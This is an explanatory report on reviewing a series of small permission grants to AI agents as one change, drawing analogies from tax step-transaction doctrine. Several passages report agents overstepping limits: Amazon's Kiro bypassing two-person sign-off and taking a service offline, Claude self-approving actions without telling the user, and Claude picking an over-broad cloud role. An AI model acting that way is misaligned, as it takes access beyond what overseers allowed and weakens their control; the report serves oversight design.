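# Treating a series of small permission grants to an AI agent as one change

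## How AI agents get permissions, and what separate approvals can miss

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions in other software to reach a goal that a person has set. Companies use agents to answer customers, write program code and place orders. What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which people usually grant one at a time. An agent might get access to a customer database one month and permission to send email without a person checking it first the next. Each grant may look too small to need much scrutiny, but enough of them can turn a drafting assistant into a system that moves money. This report covers when an organisation should review such a series of grants as one change.

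Tax courts have long faced a similar problem. Taxpayers can split one deal into formally separate steps, so the courts have developed tests for when to treat the steps as a single transaction. Some regulators also add small changes together before deciding how closely to examine them. No published rule appears to apply the tax tests to AI agents, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy and has no legal force.

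### What an agent needs permission for

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with ordinary software that can call and run external tools. The model only produces text. It receives a list of available tools and writes a structured request to use one, then the software executes the request and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts any such request as a tool invocation if it makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up a record counts as well as deleting one. The paper also separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action, so an agent with valid credentials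 may still not be authorized to issue a refund.

The coarsest control is which tools an agent can use. Data scopes narrow that access. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) contrasts permission to "read customer case 123" with the broader permission to "read all support records". It describes each handover of authority by its permissions, scope, budget and period of validity. Budgets matter because some tools spend money. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures, includes the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A spending limit of zero would have prevented the purchase while still allowing the search.

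Organisations also bundle permissions into account roles, such as "Reader" or "Administrator", and give an agent a role much as they would give one to a new employee. Bundling saves time, but it can give an agent more access than anyone intended. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when the engineer's team set it to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. It could bypass the sign-off because the access it inherited from the engineer satisfied the requirement.

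Permissions of this kind are as much a part of an agent as its model. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists execution privileges and tool access among an agent's key attributes, and warns that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

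### Prompts, saved rules and modes

An agent may have a permission but still have to ask before using it. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". But even under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user.

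When Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks to run a project's tests, its prompt offers a plain yes, a no, and "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option saves an allow rule, which Anthropic says covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Some prompts have a fourth option, which approves the command and switches the whole session to a mode without routine prompts. A person who meant to approve one test run can therefore turn off many later prompts by choosing a different option.

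Anthropic calls these settings permission modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. In acceptEdits mode, it can change files in the working folder without asking. In Plan mode, it normally only does research and writes a plan until the user approves that plan. In dontAsk mode, it refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, which suits automated jobs with a fixed list of allowed actions. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all prompts and checks.

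In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow actions in place of the user. The user's own rules apply first, with some exceptions. Most reading and editing inside the working folder is then allowed, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which checks for actions that escalate beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content. By default it blocks many kinds of action, including deploying to production, mass deletion in cloud storage and granting access rights. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

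Auto mode began as an optional preview. Claude Code's default then was to ask before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August 2026, new sessions for individual and team subscribers started in auto mode unless the subscriber had already chosen another default, as described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

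Anthropic argued for the switch to auto mode on the grounds that users had come to approve prompts out of habit. Users approved 97% of prompts, and in a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Given those figures, removing the person from routine approvals may well make individual actions safer. But it still changes what an agent may do without a person's agreement, and that change could reach an organisation that never asked for it.

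### Two ways authority grows

The August change removed a point where Claude Code had to stop for approval, without giving it a new tool. An agent's authority also grows when it gains a new ability, and different people often make these two kinds of change separately. Both count here as a *permission grant*, which is a decision that lets an agent use a tool, access data or take a kind of action it could not before, or act without an approval it needed before. An *autonomy change* is any change in what an agent may do without a person's approval, whether it results from one grant or several.

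Singapore's government makes a similar distinction. Its framework, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, asks organisations to limit both an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 20 May.

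Agents tend to gain new permissions for ordinary reasons. In July 2026 Microsoft described a pattern it called common, though it gave no figure. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. Then the job expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, so the agent needs to write as well as read. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this kind of growth "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". It also describes a related case in which no single permission is broadened. A team connects one agent to its email, documents, support tickets and source code. Each connection seems harmless when checked alone, but together they let the agent take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

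That whole is the agent's *effective authority*, meaning everything it can do with its permissions, including by combining them. Approvers rarely see it because they are asked about one more permission at a time. The classifier in Claude Code has a related limit. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. If Claude had gained the same control through a series of modest requests, each matched by a modest role, there would have been no mismatch to catch.

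### The problem in symbols

Many organisations keep a more demanding examination for large changes and let small ones through on routine sign-off. Call the demanding one a *full review*, and the size of change at which it becomes compulsory the *review threshold*, T. Suppose the organisation scores each grant for size, so that a series of n grants has sizes s₁, s₂, … sₙ. The problem is that both of these can hold at once:

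sᵢ < T for every single grant, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ T.

Even if every approver is careful and judges their own grant correctly, the procedure only compares each sᵢ with T and never checks the total.

Permissions can simply add up, but they can also combine to allow more than the sum of what each allows alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a similar problem for actions, in which an agent makes a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but whose compound effect exceeds the scope anyone intended. Access controls that check one call at a time cannot detect this. The definition covers tool calls, and applying it to the permissions behind them is an extension, though a natural one.

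Published work suggests that permissions accumulate, but says little about how often a series of small grants is the cause. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* states that agent roles gain permissions over time, and warns that organisations which review them only once a year let this drift go unnoticed for months. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or letting it expire. Wang and colleagues placed 44 of their 695 incidents under "overextension of delegated authority". That category includes single grants that outlive their purpose as well as permissions that spread gradually, so the figure does not show how many incidents involved a series of small grants.

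### A running example

In this invented example, a company scores each permission grant in points and requires a full review for any grant of 10 points or more. On 1 March, after a full review, it approves a customer-support agent that reads tickets and drafts replies for a person to send. The permissions approved that day are the *baseline* against which the company measures later changes. The company then makes six further grants.

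| Grant | Date | What the agent may now do | How its authority grows | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March | Read customer accounts | New ability | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 April | Send routine replies without approval | Approval removed | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 April | Issue refunds up to $50, with approval | New ability | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 May | Issue refunds up to $200, without approval | Limit raised and approval removed | 4 | 12 |
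| 5 | 8 June | Edit customers' payout details | New ability | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 July | Run overnight, unattended | Supervision removed | 3 | 19 |

No grant scores more than 4, so none triggers a full review. Together the six grants score 19, nearly twice the threshold of 10, which the total passes with the fourth grant. The agent that the company examined on 1 March could not send a message on its own. If refunds go to the payout details on file, the agent running on 1 July can open a customer's account, change those details, refund up to $200 and write to the customer about it, all overnight, though none of the six approvals was for that combination.

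The table doesn't show how the series came about. A manager who wanted an autonomous refund agent from the start could have split the project into smaller requests to stay under 10 points (*deliberate splitting*). Or six people could each have made one request for a sensible reason, with nobody intending the total (*unplanned accumulation*). The permissions on 1 July are the same either way, but a test that depends on intent may treat the two histories very differently.

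### What an aggregation rule has to decide

An *aggregation rule* defines when an organisation must add separate grants together and review them as one change. The organisation must first decide which grants belong together. All six grants in this series concern the same agent, but running overnight has no obvious link to reading accounts, and a rule that covers every grant will produce a great many reviews. A rule limited to grants that directly concern money would still catch this series, since grants 3, 4 and 5 total 11 points on their own.

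The *look-back period*, which is how long earlier grants keep counting together with new ones, matters as much. With a 30-day look-back, the company would count at most two of these grants and at most 8 points at once. The rule also needs a measure of size. The points in the table are a crude one because editing payout details scores 4 whether or not the agent can also issue refunds.

Finally, the rule needs a consequence for crossing the threshold. It could delay only the newest grant, or also reopen the earlier ones. On 15 May, the first option would delay a $200 refund limit, while the second would also mean re-examining an agent that has been sending its own replies for six weeks.

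## The tax doctrine that treats several steps as one transaction

The step transaction doctrine lets a US court treat formally separate steps as one transaction when deciding how much federal tax someone owes. Judges created the doctrine in the 1930s and 1940s. In 2010 Congress wrote a related rule into the tax code, the economic substance doctrine, which targets deals with no real purpose or effect besides saving tax. Sancilio (2016), in *Clarifying (or Is It Codifying?) the "Notably Abstruse"*, treats both as examples of how courts sometimes look past a deal's technical form and tax its substance.

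### Why tax depends on where a transaction ends

The US income tax system generally taxes a gain when an event such as a sale occurs, rather than as the asset rises in value, and it measures income one year at a time. Tax officials therefore have to divide business activity into separate transactions. But Grossberg (2018) points out in *Attacking Tax Shelters* that companies often deal with each other for so long that it is hard to tell where one transaction ends and another begins.

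Congress also exempts some events from immediate tax. Someone who moves business property into a new company in exchange for its shares usually owes nothing at that point, because they still own the same thing in a different form. An owner who wants to do something taxable can therefore look for a way to split it into exempt steps that end in the same place. In a 1982 decision quoted in The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), the US Tax Court compared this to travelling from A to D with stops at B and C made only to change the tax.

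### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. The appeals court explained in *Helvering v. Gregory* that if United had sold the shares, it would have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed more tax when United paid her the money as a dividend. She used an exemption for corporate reorganisations instead. On 18 September she set up a company called Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33 and, after deducting $57,325.45 as their cost, reported a gain of $76,007.88.

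Each step really happened, and together they matched the wording of the exemption. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Averill was a valid corporation and that Gregory had the right to reduce her taxes by lawful means. But it held that Congress had meant the exemption for reorganisations of a business, and Averill never conducted any business. It existed for six days to pass on some shares. The Court disregarded Averill and upheld a tax calculated as though United had paid Gregory the sale proceeds as a dividend.

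In *Minnesota Tea Co. v. Helvering* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court treated two payments as one. Minnesota Tea had transferred its remaining assets to another company for shares and $426,842.52 in cash. It would owe no tax on cash it distributed to its stockholders under the reorganisation plan, but it would owe tax on gain from cash it used to pay creditors. The company gave all the cash to its stockholders, who had agreed to pay its debts of $106,471.73 and did so. The Court treated that amount as a payment by the company to its creditors, with the stockholders as a "mere conduit". It wrote that the outcome was "not made a different result because reached by following a devious path". The Court did not reclassify the remaining $320,000 or so, which the stockholders kept.

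The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945) concerned a company, owned by Minnie Miller and her husband, whose only asset was an apartment building. The company negotiated for several months with the building's lessees and reached an oral agreement to sell it to them. When the parties met on 22 February 1940 to put the agreement in writing, the company's lawyer told them the sale could not go ahead, because the company would owe a large income tax. The next day the company transferred the building to the Millers as a liquidating dividend, a payout that empties a company of its assets. Under the rules of the time, the company owed no tax on such a transfer. The Millers then contracted to sell the building to the lessees' sister on substantially the same terms, and credited her with $1,000 that the lessees had already paid the company.

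The Tax Court found that the company had been the seller all along. An appeals court drew different inferences from the same record and decided that the company had called off its sale. The Supreme Court restored the Tax Court's decision because evidence supported it. The Millers' brief ownership of the building therefore did not affect the tax, although they had owned it for every other purpose.

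In all three cases the Court disregarded an intermediary, but it did not set out a general test for when to do so. Grossberg notes that the Court's early opinions used the language of several doctrines interchangeably.

### A gain of $36 or $90

Combining steps can also change the tax when there is no intermediary to remove. In an example from Grossberg, George owns property worth $100 with a *basis* (the amount subtracted from the price to find the gain) of $10. He transfers the property to a new company, Newco, for all 100 of its shares. Ten days later he sells 40 shares to Isabella for $40.

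The exemption for moving property into a company applies only if the people who contribute it end up with control, meaning at least 80% of the shares. George owns 100% immediately after the first step but only 60% after the sale, so the tax depends on whether the sale is part of the same transaction.

| | Steps kept separate | Steps combined |
|---|---|---|
| George's holding for the 80% rule | 100% | 60% |
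| Gain on moving the property into Newco | Exempt for now | $100 − $10 = $90 |
| Gain on selling 40 shares | $40 − $4 = $36 | None left to tax |
| Gain taxed now | $36 | $90 |
| Gain still untaxed | $54 | None |

The $4 in the table is the 40 shares' portion of the original $10 basis. The other 60 shares have the remaining $6 of basis, so George still has an untaxed gain of $54 on them. Combining the steps makes him pay tax on that $54 now, even though he has not sold those shares.

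If George had sold only 20 shares, he would have kept exactly 80%, and his gain would have been $18 whether or not a court combined the steps. Selling a 21st share takes him below the 80% line, so his gain is $18.90 if the steps are separate and $90 if they are combined. Similarly, combining two grants to an AI agent makes no difference unless their total reaches the review threshold.

### The three tests and their reach

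Courts now use three tests to decide whether to combine steps. Under the *binding-commitment test*, they combine steps if the parties were already obligated to take the later ones when they took the first. Under the *interdependence test*, they combine steps if the earlier ones would have been pointless without the later ones. Under the *end-result test*, they combine steps if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of a plan to reach one result.

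Courts generally treat the binding-commitment test as the narrowest, but they have ranked the other two differently. Keinan (2007) reports in *Rethinking the Role of the Judicial Step Transaction Principle* that in 1987 the Tax Court called the end-result test the most far-reaching. Grossberg recounts that in 2011 the same court described the interdependence test as the most permissive.

Judges often apply more than one test to the same facts, and they disagree on how many the government has to satisfy. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that one is enough, while other courts have wanted more. Another appeals court called the tests "notably abstruse", even for tax law. Keinan would keep the interdependence and end-result tests, require both, and treat a binding commitment only as strong evidence. Grossberg would replace all three with two new tests. Because tax lawyers still argue about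 the doctrine, an organisation that borrows from it will have to choose its own version.

### What courts may not do, and what time can prove

The doctrine lets courts redescribe a deal quite freely, but they cannot invent parts of it. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that the doctrine cannot "generate events which never took place" to support a larger tax bill. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has acknowledged that its alternative account of a transaction must be plausible and explain all the results.

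The U.S. Tax Court applied this limit in *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm.* (1988). Esmark disposed of its energy subsidiary through a deal that involved a public offer by the oil company Mobil. The IRS asked the court to tax the deal as a simpler transaction. The court refused because, as The Tax Adviser explains, the IRS's version would have added steps that had not occurred. Each step Esmark took had lasting economic consequences, unlike the creation of Averill, which existed for six days.

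Writers disagree about whether courts may reorder steps. Keinan thinks they may, and that they may also disregard steps they consider unnecessary. The Tax Adviser's article concludes that the IRS generally cannot reorder steps and that courts are reluctant to do so.

The doctrine sets no fixed period within which steps count as one transaction. According to a tax treatise Grossberg cites, courts have combined events five years apart and refused to combine events 30 minutes apart. The time between steps matters mainly as evidence of planning. If one deal closes an hour after another, the parties probably arranged both in advance, because few people could devise and complete the second deal in an hour.

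Keinan contrasts two cases in which a subsidiary paid its parent company a large dividend before the parent sold it. In Waterman Steamship, a buyer offered $3.5 million for two subsidiaries. Waterman proposed instead that the subsidiaries first pay it $2.8 million in dividends, with money advanced by the buyer, and that the buyer then pay $700,000 for them. The whole sequence took 90 minutes on 21 January 1955, and the court treated it as one transaction. In Litton Industries, a subsidiary paid a $30 million dividend about six months before a buyer acquired it. The Tax Court kept those steps separate, partly because of the gap and partly because nobody had arranged a sale when the subsidiary declared the dividend.

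Two steps taken on the same day can still be separate transactions. In the D.C. Circuit's *Bruce v. Helvering* (1935), a shareholder had already made a binding sale when the buyer told her about a second deal he wanted. That deal went through later the same day. The court treated the two deals as separate because she had completed the first before she knew about the second. It wrote that the result would have been the same if they had been thirty or sixty days apart.

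This suggests that a short look-back period would be a poor substitute for asking how permission grants are connected. A 30-day rule would have correctly separated the dividend and sale in Litton, but only by luck, and it would have joined the two deals in Bruce. The advantage of a fixed period is that a busy approver can apply it without investigating.

### Judging a series before it is finished

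Some of this reasoning applies by analogy to permission grants. In Gregory's case, the Supreme Court looked beyond the exemption's wording and asked what Congress had meant it to cover. An organisation can similarly ask what its review threshold is meant to catch. In the running example, the 10-point threshold presumably exists so that someone examines any large increase in what the support agent can do. The six grants together defeat that purpose.

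George's shares are a closer model for permission grants than Gregory's, because grants usually stay in force. The Court could disregard Averill because it no longer existed and only the transfer remained. The support agent, however, gained access to customer accounts on 10 March and still has it on 1 July, so a reviewer who combines the six grants cannot disregard any of them and has to work out what all six allow together.

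The rule against inventing steps is harder to apply to permission grants. By 20 April the agent's running total is 8 points, and it can issue refunds only with approval. If a reviewer suspects that the team will soon ask to remove that approval, adding 4 points for the expected request would trigger a full review of authority nobody has requested. It seems fairer to count only grants already made or formally requested, while still asking the team what it plans next. A tax court doesn't have this difficulty, because by the time it hears a case the later steps have either happened or not.

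Courts also have much more time than a permission reviewer. Gregory sold her shares in September 1928, and the Supreme Court ruled in January 1935. The delay did not prevent a remedy because the only question was how much tax she owed. A permission reviewer has to decide on 8 June whether the support agent may edit payout details, without knowing that someone will ask on 1 July to let it run overnight. By the time the series is complete, the agent has the combined authority and may have used it. Removing a permission then will not recover a refund that went to the wrong account.

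The reviewer will therefore make more mistakes than a court with a full record, and even with a full record two courts disagreed about the Millers' building. Combining barely related grants wastes some review time, but failing to combine grants that belong together can let through irreversible harm. That is a reason to combine grants on weaker evidence than a court would want, at least for agents that can move money or delete data. The reviewer still shouldn't combine everything, because reviewers who see too many harmless cases may start approving them out of habit, as Claude Code's users did with prompts.

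Tax law has one procedure for judging a series of steps in advance. A taxpayer can ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on how it would tax a planned transaction, and must disclose all the relevant facts. To get an advance ruling that a merger was a tax-free reorganisation, companies had to declare that the acquired company's shareholders had no "plan or intention" to reduce their new holdings below half the value of the old company's stock. The court noted this requirement in a 1982 case that Grossberg discusses.

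An organisation could ask for a similar declaration with each permission request, covering any further access the team expects to seek. A manager who wanted an autonomous refund agent from the start would then have to disclose the plan on 10 March or make a false statement. But the declaration would not stop permissions from accumulating without a plan, since six people with unrelated reasons could each truthfully say they planned to request nothing more.

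## The binding-commitment test

Under the binding-commitment test, a court combines steps if the parties were already obligated to take the later ones when they took the first. The test depends on that obligation, whereas a declaration about future requests depends on what a team intends and is willing to admit. The test's wording comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a case about a telephone company that split itself in two.

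Pacific Telephone, a subsidiary of AT&T, served four western states. In 1961 it moved its business in Oregon, Washington and Idaho into a new company, Northwest, and received all of Northwest's shares. It planned to pass the shares on to its own shareholders, chiefly AT&T, but it also wanted to raise cash in stages. On 29 September 1961 it gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57% of Northwest at $16 a share, when the shares were worth about $26. It offered its shareholders the other 43% in June 1963.

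Shareholders who buy from their company at such a discount normally owe income tax on it, as they would on a dividend. Congress had exempted spin-offs, but only if the parent distributed all its shares in the subsidiary, or at least enough for 80% control. The Gordons, who bought 256 shares at a total discount of about $2,560, reported no income. They argued that the 1961 and 1963 offerings were one distribution of the whole subsidiary.

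An appeals court agreed because Pacific had distributed everything by the time of the dispute, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In 1961 Pacific had told shareholders only that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, as it needed new capital. It had not promised to sell any particular number of shares, on any date or at any price. The Court called it "little more than a fortuity" that Pacific had finished the distribution before the case began.

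US income tax works year by year, and the Gordons had to report their 1961 income long before June 1963. If their tax had depended on a second offering, nobody could have calculated it when it was due, and the question might have stayed open indefinitely. The Court therefore held that a first step must be "identifiable as such at the time it is made", which requires a binding commitment to the later steps. Those steps can still fall in different tax years.

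In *Gordon*, the steps could be combined only if there was a binding commitment. Courts that accept any one of the three tests treat a commitment as sufficient but not necessary. Some courts have also narrowed the test. Grossberg recounts that a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it applies only to transactions spanning several years, which would exclude four months of permission grants. But the concern about timing still applies well to such grants, because an approver needs to know on the day of a request what the request is part of.

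### An option is not a commitment

Two parties can plan a series of steps in detail and complete it without being committed to it. The Tax Court's 2010 Klauer decision, reproduced in GiftLaw's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, concerned a family company that owned 2,581 acres near Taos, New Mexico. A conservation charity, the Trust for Public Land, wanted all of the land but relied on funding from Congress that varied from year to year. On 23 January 2001 the Trust paid $10,000 for options to buy the land in three yearly phases. By March 2003 it had bought everything, for $15 million.

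The company said it had sold each parcel for less than its value at the time, and it treated the difference as a charitable gift, which reduced its owners' taxes. The IRS argued that there was no gift because the company had really sold all the land on 23 January 2001, when it was worth the $15 million that the Trust eventually paid. It pointed out that the company had to sell whenever the Trust exercised an option. The Trust had also lobbied Congress and repeatedly renegotiated the terms to complete the purchase.

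The court found no binding commitment. The Trust didn't have to exercise any of its options, and buying one parcel did not oblige it to buy the next. The company had prepared for the possibility that the Trust would stop buying by insisting that the first parcel lie on the outer edge of the property, so that the company would still own the interior.

### An easy escape

Anyone who wants to keep steps separate can get around the test by leaving the last step optional, even if they are sure to take it. One federal court warned that the whole doctrine would be a "dead letter" if it reached only steps the parties were bound to take. In the McDonald's case, another federal court stretched "commitment" to cover a sale that was only very likely.

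People can apply the test on the first day, using existing documents, without having to reconstruct private intentions or wait to see what happens. The Gordons, for example, could have read Pacific's plan in 1961 and seen that it did not promise a second offering. This advantage is even more useful to someone approving an agent's permissions than to a taxpayer.

But predictable rules are also easier to evade. A manager who knows that grants are combined only when there is a binding commitment will avoid making one. An approver who finds a commitment therefore has a good reason to combine the grants, but the absence of one is little evidence that they are separate.

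### The British middle position

British courts have looked for more than a plan but less than an obligation. In the Ramsay case of 1981, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered schemes whose steps cancelled each other out but left a tax loss on paper. It looked at each scheme as a whole and found no real loss. The Court of Appeal's *Timothy Watts v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) describes this approach as ordinary interpretation of statutes. Judges work out what kind of transaction Parliament meant a tax rule to cover, then decide whether the transaction, viewed realistically, is of that kind.

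Later courts had to decide how certain the remaining steps must be. The House of Lords gave a strict answer in 1988 in *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen); Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments*, usually known as Craven v White. The owners of a company were discussing a merger with one firm and a sale to another. Before either deal was settled, they exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which later sold the business to the second firm. The tax authority wanted to treat the exchange and the later sale as a direct sale by the owners.

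The judges refused by three votes to two. One of their conditions for combining steps was that, when the parties took the intermediate step, there was "no practical likelihood" that the later steps would not follow. Lord Oliver, in the majority, wrote that this meant more than "planned or thought out in advance". The parties had to have agreed the main terms. This standard is still looser than the one in *Gordon*, because a sale can be practically certain before anyone is bound to complete it.

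Tax planners responded by building in some doubt. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), the parties used matching options on government bonds to create a tax loss. They argued that the options were separate because they might not exercise both if the bond price fell below 90. According to Taxation (2004), the House of Lords thought they had picked that price to create an artificial doubt. The House disregarded this "commercially irrelevant contingency" and treated the options as one transaction.

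The Upper Tribunal's *Andrew Berry v HM Revenue and Customs* (2011) describes another scheme, whose promoters advised that there had to be at least a 7% chance of the price falling far enough to prevent the last step. Berry bought government securities for about £6.5 million and sold them half an hour later for about £6.1 million, to a buyer that had already paid him the difference for an option. If the price had fallen, he could have backed out of the purchase and returned roughly what he had received for the option. Apart from fees, he stood to lose nothing either way. The tribunal rejected his claim to a £400,000 loss.

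According to vLex's *George R Bretten QC*, a later tribunal took a two-part rule from Berry's case. Steps form one transaction if the parties had to complete them all, or if they expected to and there was no practical likelihood that they would not. One way to judge that likelihood is to ask what the parties would lose by stopping. In a case reported by Tax Journal, a tribunal noted that without a planned share sale, the taxpayer would have had a gain with no loss to set against it.

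In 2021 the UK Supreme Court relaxed the standard in its Rossendale decision, which the Court of Appeal quotes in Watts. The Supreme Court said it is enough that the parties planned the later steps when they took the first one, and that those steps did happen, even if they were not "bound to happen". This brings the British approach close to the end-result test. Craven v White also required the later steps to have happened. An approver deciding in advance cannot know whether they will, and so can borrow only the part about how likely they look today.

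### What could commit an organisation to a later grant

One difficulty with extending these cases to AI agents is that a binding commitment is usually a contractual obligation, as Grossberg notes. Many permission decisions take place inside a single organisation, which cannot contract with itself and can usually change its plans. Read literally, the test would rarely treat a series of these decisions as one change.

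An organisation could adapt the test by treating a later grant as committed if it has promised the grant to an outsider, or if the grant will take effect unless someone stops it.

A supplier contract can create a commitment to an outsider. Suppose the company in the running example promises a payments firm that, from 15 May, its support agent will issue refunds without staff approval. Refusing that permission in May would break the contract. If the contract only allows the company to add the service later, the company has an option, like the Trust's in Klauer, and can still refuse the permission.

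An automatic promotion rule, which gives an agent more authority once it meets an accuracy target, is a different kind of commitment from Pacific's. Pacific's directors still had to decide whether to make a second offering, when and at what price. A company with a promotion rule has already decided to grant the authority if the agent meets the target, and only the agent's score remains uncertain.

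A signed rollout plan commits the company at signing if the stages take effect on set dates without further approval. If each stage needs a new approval, the plan resembles Pacific's, which shareholders had also approved, and the company is not committed. It might still be practically certain to continue, perhaps because it has already cut the staff who used to do the work.

Developers also often merge new code into the main version of a program but leave it inactive behind a switch. This suggests that someone expects to use the code, but it doesn't oblige anyone to turn it on. A switch on a timer does create a commitment, because the new ability will become active unless someone intervenes. If a developer can turn on the switch without asking, the approver should treat the permission as already granted.

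### The support agent with a promotion rule

The company requires a full review at 10 points. Its six grants total 19, but none exceeds 4. Without any commitment linking the grants, the test does not combine them, so the company holds no full review. This is true whether six people acted separately or one manager planned the whole series in March and told no one.

Now suppose that on 1 April the company adopts a rule that gives the agent grants 2, 3 and 4 as it meets three accuracy targets. The agent will first send routine replies without approval (3 points), then issue refunds up to $50 with approval (3 points), and finally issue refunds up to $200 without approval (4 points). These add up to 10 points, so the company must hold a full review on 1 April, before the agent has sent any replies without approval. The company may not have another occasion to review the changes, since nobody has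 to approve grants 3 and 4 when the agent meets their targets.

The agent might miss a target. In *Gordon* the Court did not want a tax bill to depend on "events that might or might not happen", and a strict reader could object to relying on accuracy scores for the same reason. Under *Craven v White*, the result would depend on how likely the agent is to meet the target. If staff already send 98% of the agent's drafts unchanged and the first target is 95%, promotion is practically certain. The agent has never handled refunds, so its performance there is much harder to predict. The company would be safer counting all three grants whatever the odds, because a new model from its supplier could lift the agent past a target overnight.

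The team could avoid the full review with a small change to the rule. Meeting a target would only trigger a recommendation to promote the agent, and a manager would decide.

| What the company adopts on 1 April | Only obligations and automatic steps count | Practically certain steps count too |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion rule | No grants combined | No grants combined |
| Automatic promotion | 10 points, full review | 10 points, full review |
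| Recommended promotion, manager decides | No grants combined | 10 points and a full review, if the agent will almost certainly meet the targets and the manager will almost certainly agree |

The British standard is useful for the last row, because a manager's approval may be little more than a formality. An organisation could check how often its managers have refused a recommended promotion before accepting their approval as a reason to keep grants separate.

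Even with the automatic rule, the review covers only part of the series. The company gave the agent access to customer accounts on 10 March, before the rule existed, and the rule does not include editing payout details or running overnight. So the reviewers on 1 April would have no reason to consider an agent that can change where a refund goes and then issue it while nobody is watching. If the rule had set a lower refund limit and scored 9 points, there would have been no full review.

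### Does a commitment justify an early review?

The argument for using this test on agents is that a commitment makes later grants foreseeable, so an organisation can review them now and therefore should.

A commitment usually makes later grants foreseeable. A promotion rule specifies the permissions it will give. A supplier contract may promise only whatever access the service needs, so the company knows just that more authority is coming. But grants can also be foreseeable without a commitment. Pacific announced in 1961 that it expected to sell the rest of Northwest within about three years, and it did so in less than two. If foreseeability is the reason for an early review, it applies to openly announced plans too, and a test limited to commitments is too narrow.

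An organisation can answer only some of its review questions in advance. On 1 April the reviewers can work out what the agent could do with all three permissions, whether $200 is a sensible limit and who would notice a wrong refund. But they have no record yet of how the agent handles real refunds, and the supplier may replace the underlying model before 15 May, so the company would still need a brief check at each promotion.

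Even when an early review is possible, the company should hold one only if it's better than waiting. The commitment is a reason not to wait, because refusing becomes harder afterward. After signing the supplier contract, the company can refuse the access only by breaking its promise. Once a promotion rule is running, someone has to notice a problem and step in. The best time for the review is therefore before the company signs the contract or adopts the rule, even if it has already made an earlier grant in the series. Some of the review work will be wasted on targets the agent never meets.

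The company can withdraw its promotion rule at any time, but this is a weaker argument against finding a commitment than it would be in tax law, where Pacific's freedom to change its plans decided the case. The power to withdraw a rule protects the company only if someone is paying attention, and companies adopt automatic rules partly so that nobody has to. The company could instead require a named person to confirm each promotion before it takes effect. That would remove the commitment, but the company would be back to separate approvals worth 3 or 4 points each, none of which triggers a full review.

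## The interdependence test

The interdependence test doesn't require a promise, so it can cover series of permission grants that the binding-commitment test misses. Courts that use it ask whether one step would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series", a phrase they took from a 1938 study by Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet. For permissions, the question becomes whether an earlier grant would have been worth making without the later ones.

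Two appeals court decisions, one for the government and one largely for the taxpayers, show how judges apply it.

### Purchases that needed a liquidation

The Fifth Circuit's *Security Industrial Insurance Company v. United States of America* (1983) concerned Security, a Louisiana life insurer that grew by buying its rivals. In 1970 its controlling shareholder, E.J. Ourso, wanted to buy a company called Southern. Security's accounts showed a deficit, which made banks reluctant to lend. One agreed to lend over $2 million, but only if Security's shareholders first set up a holding company.

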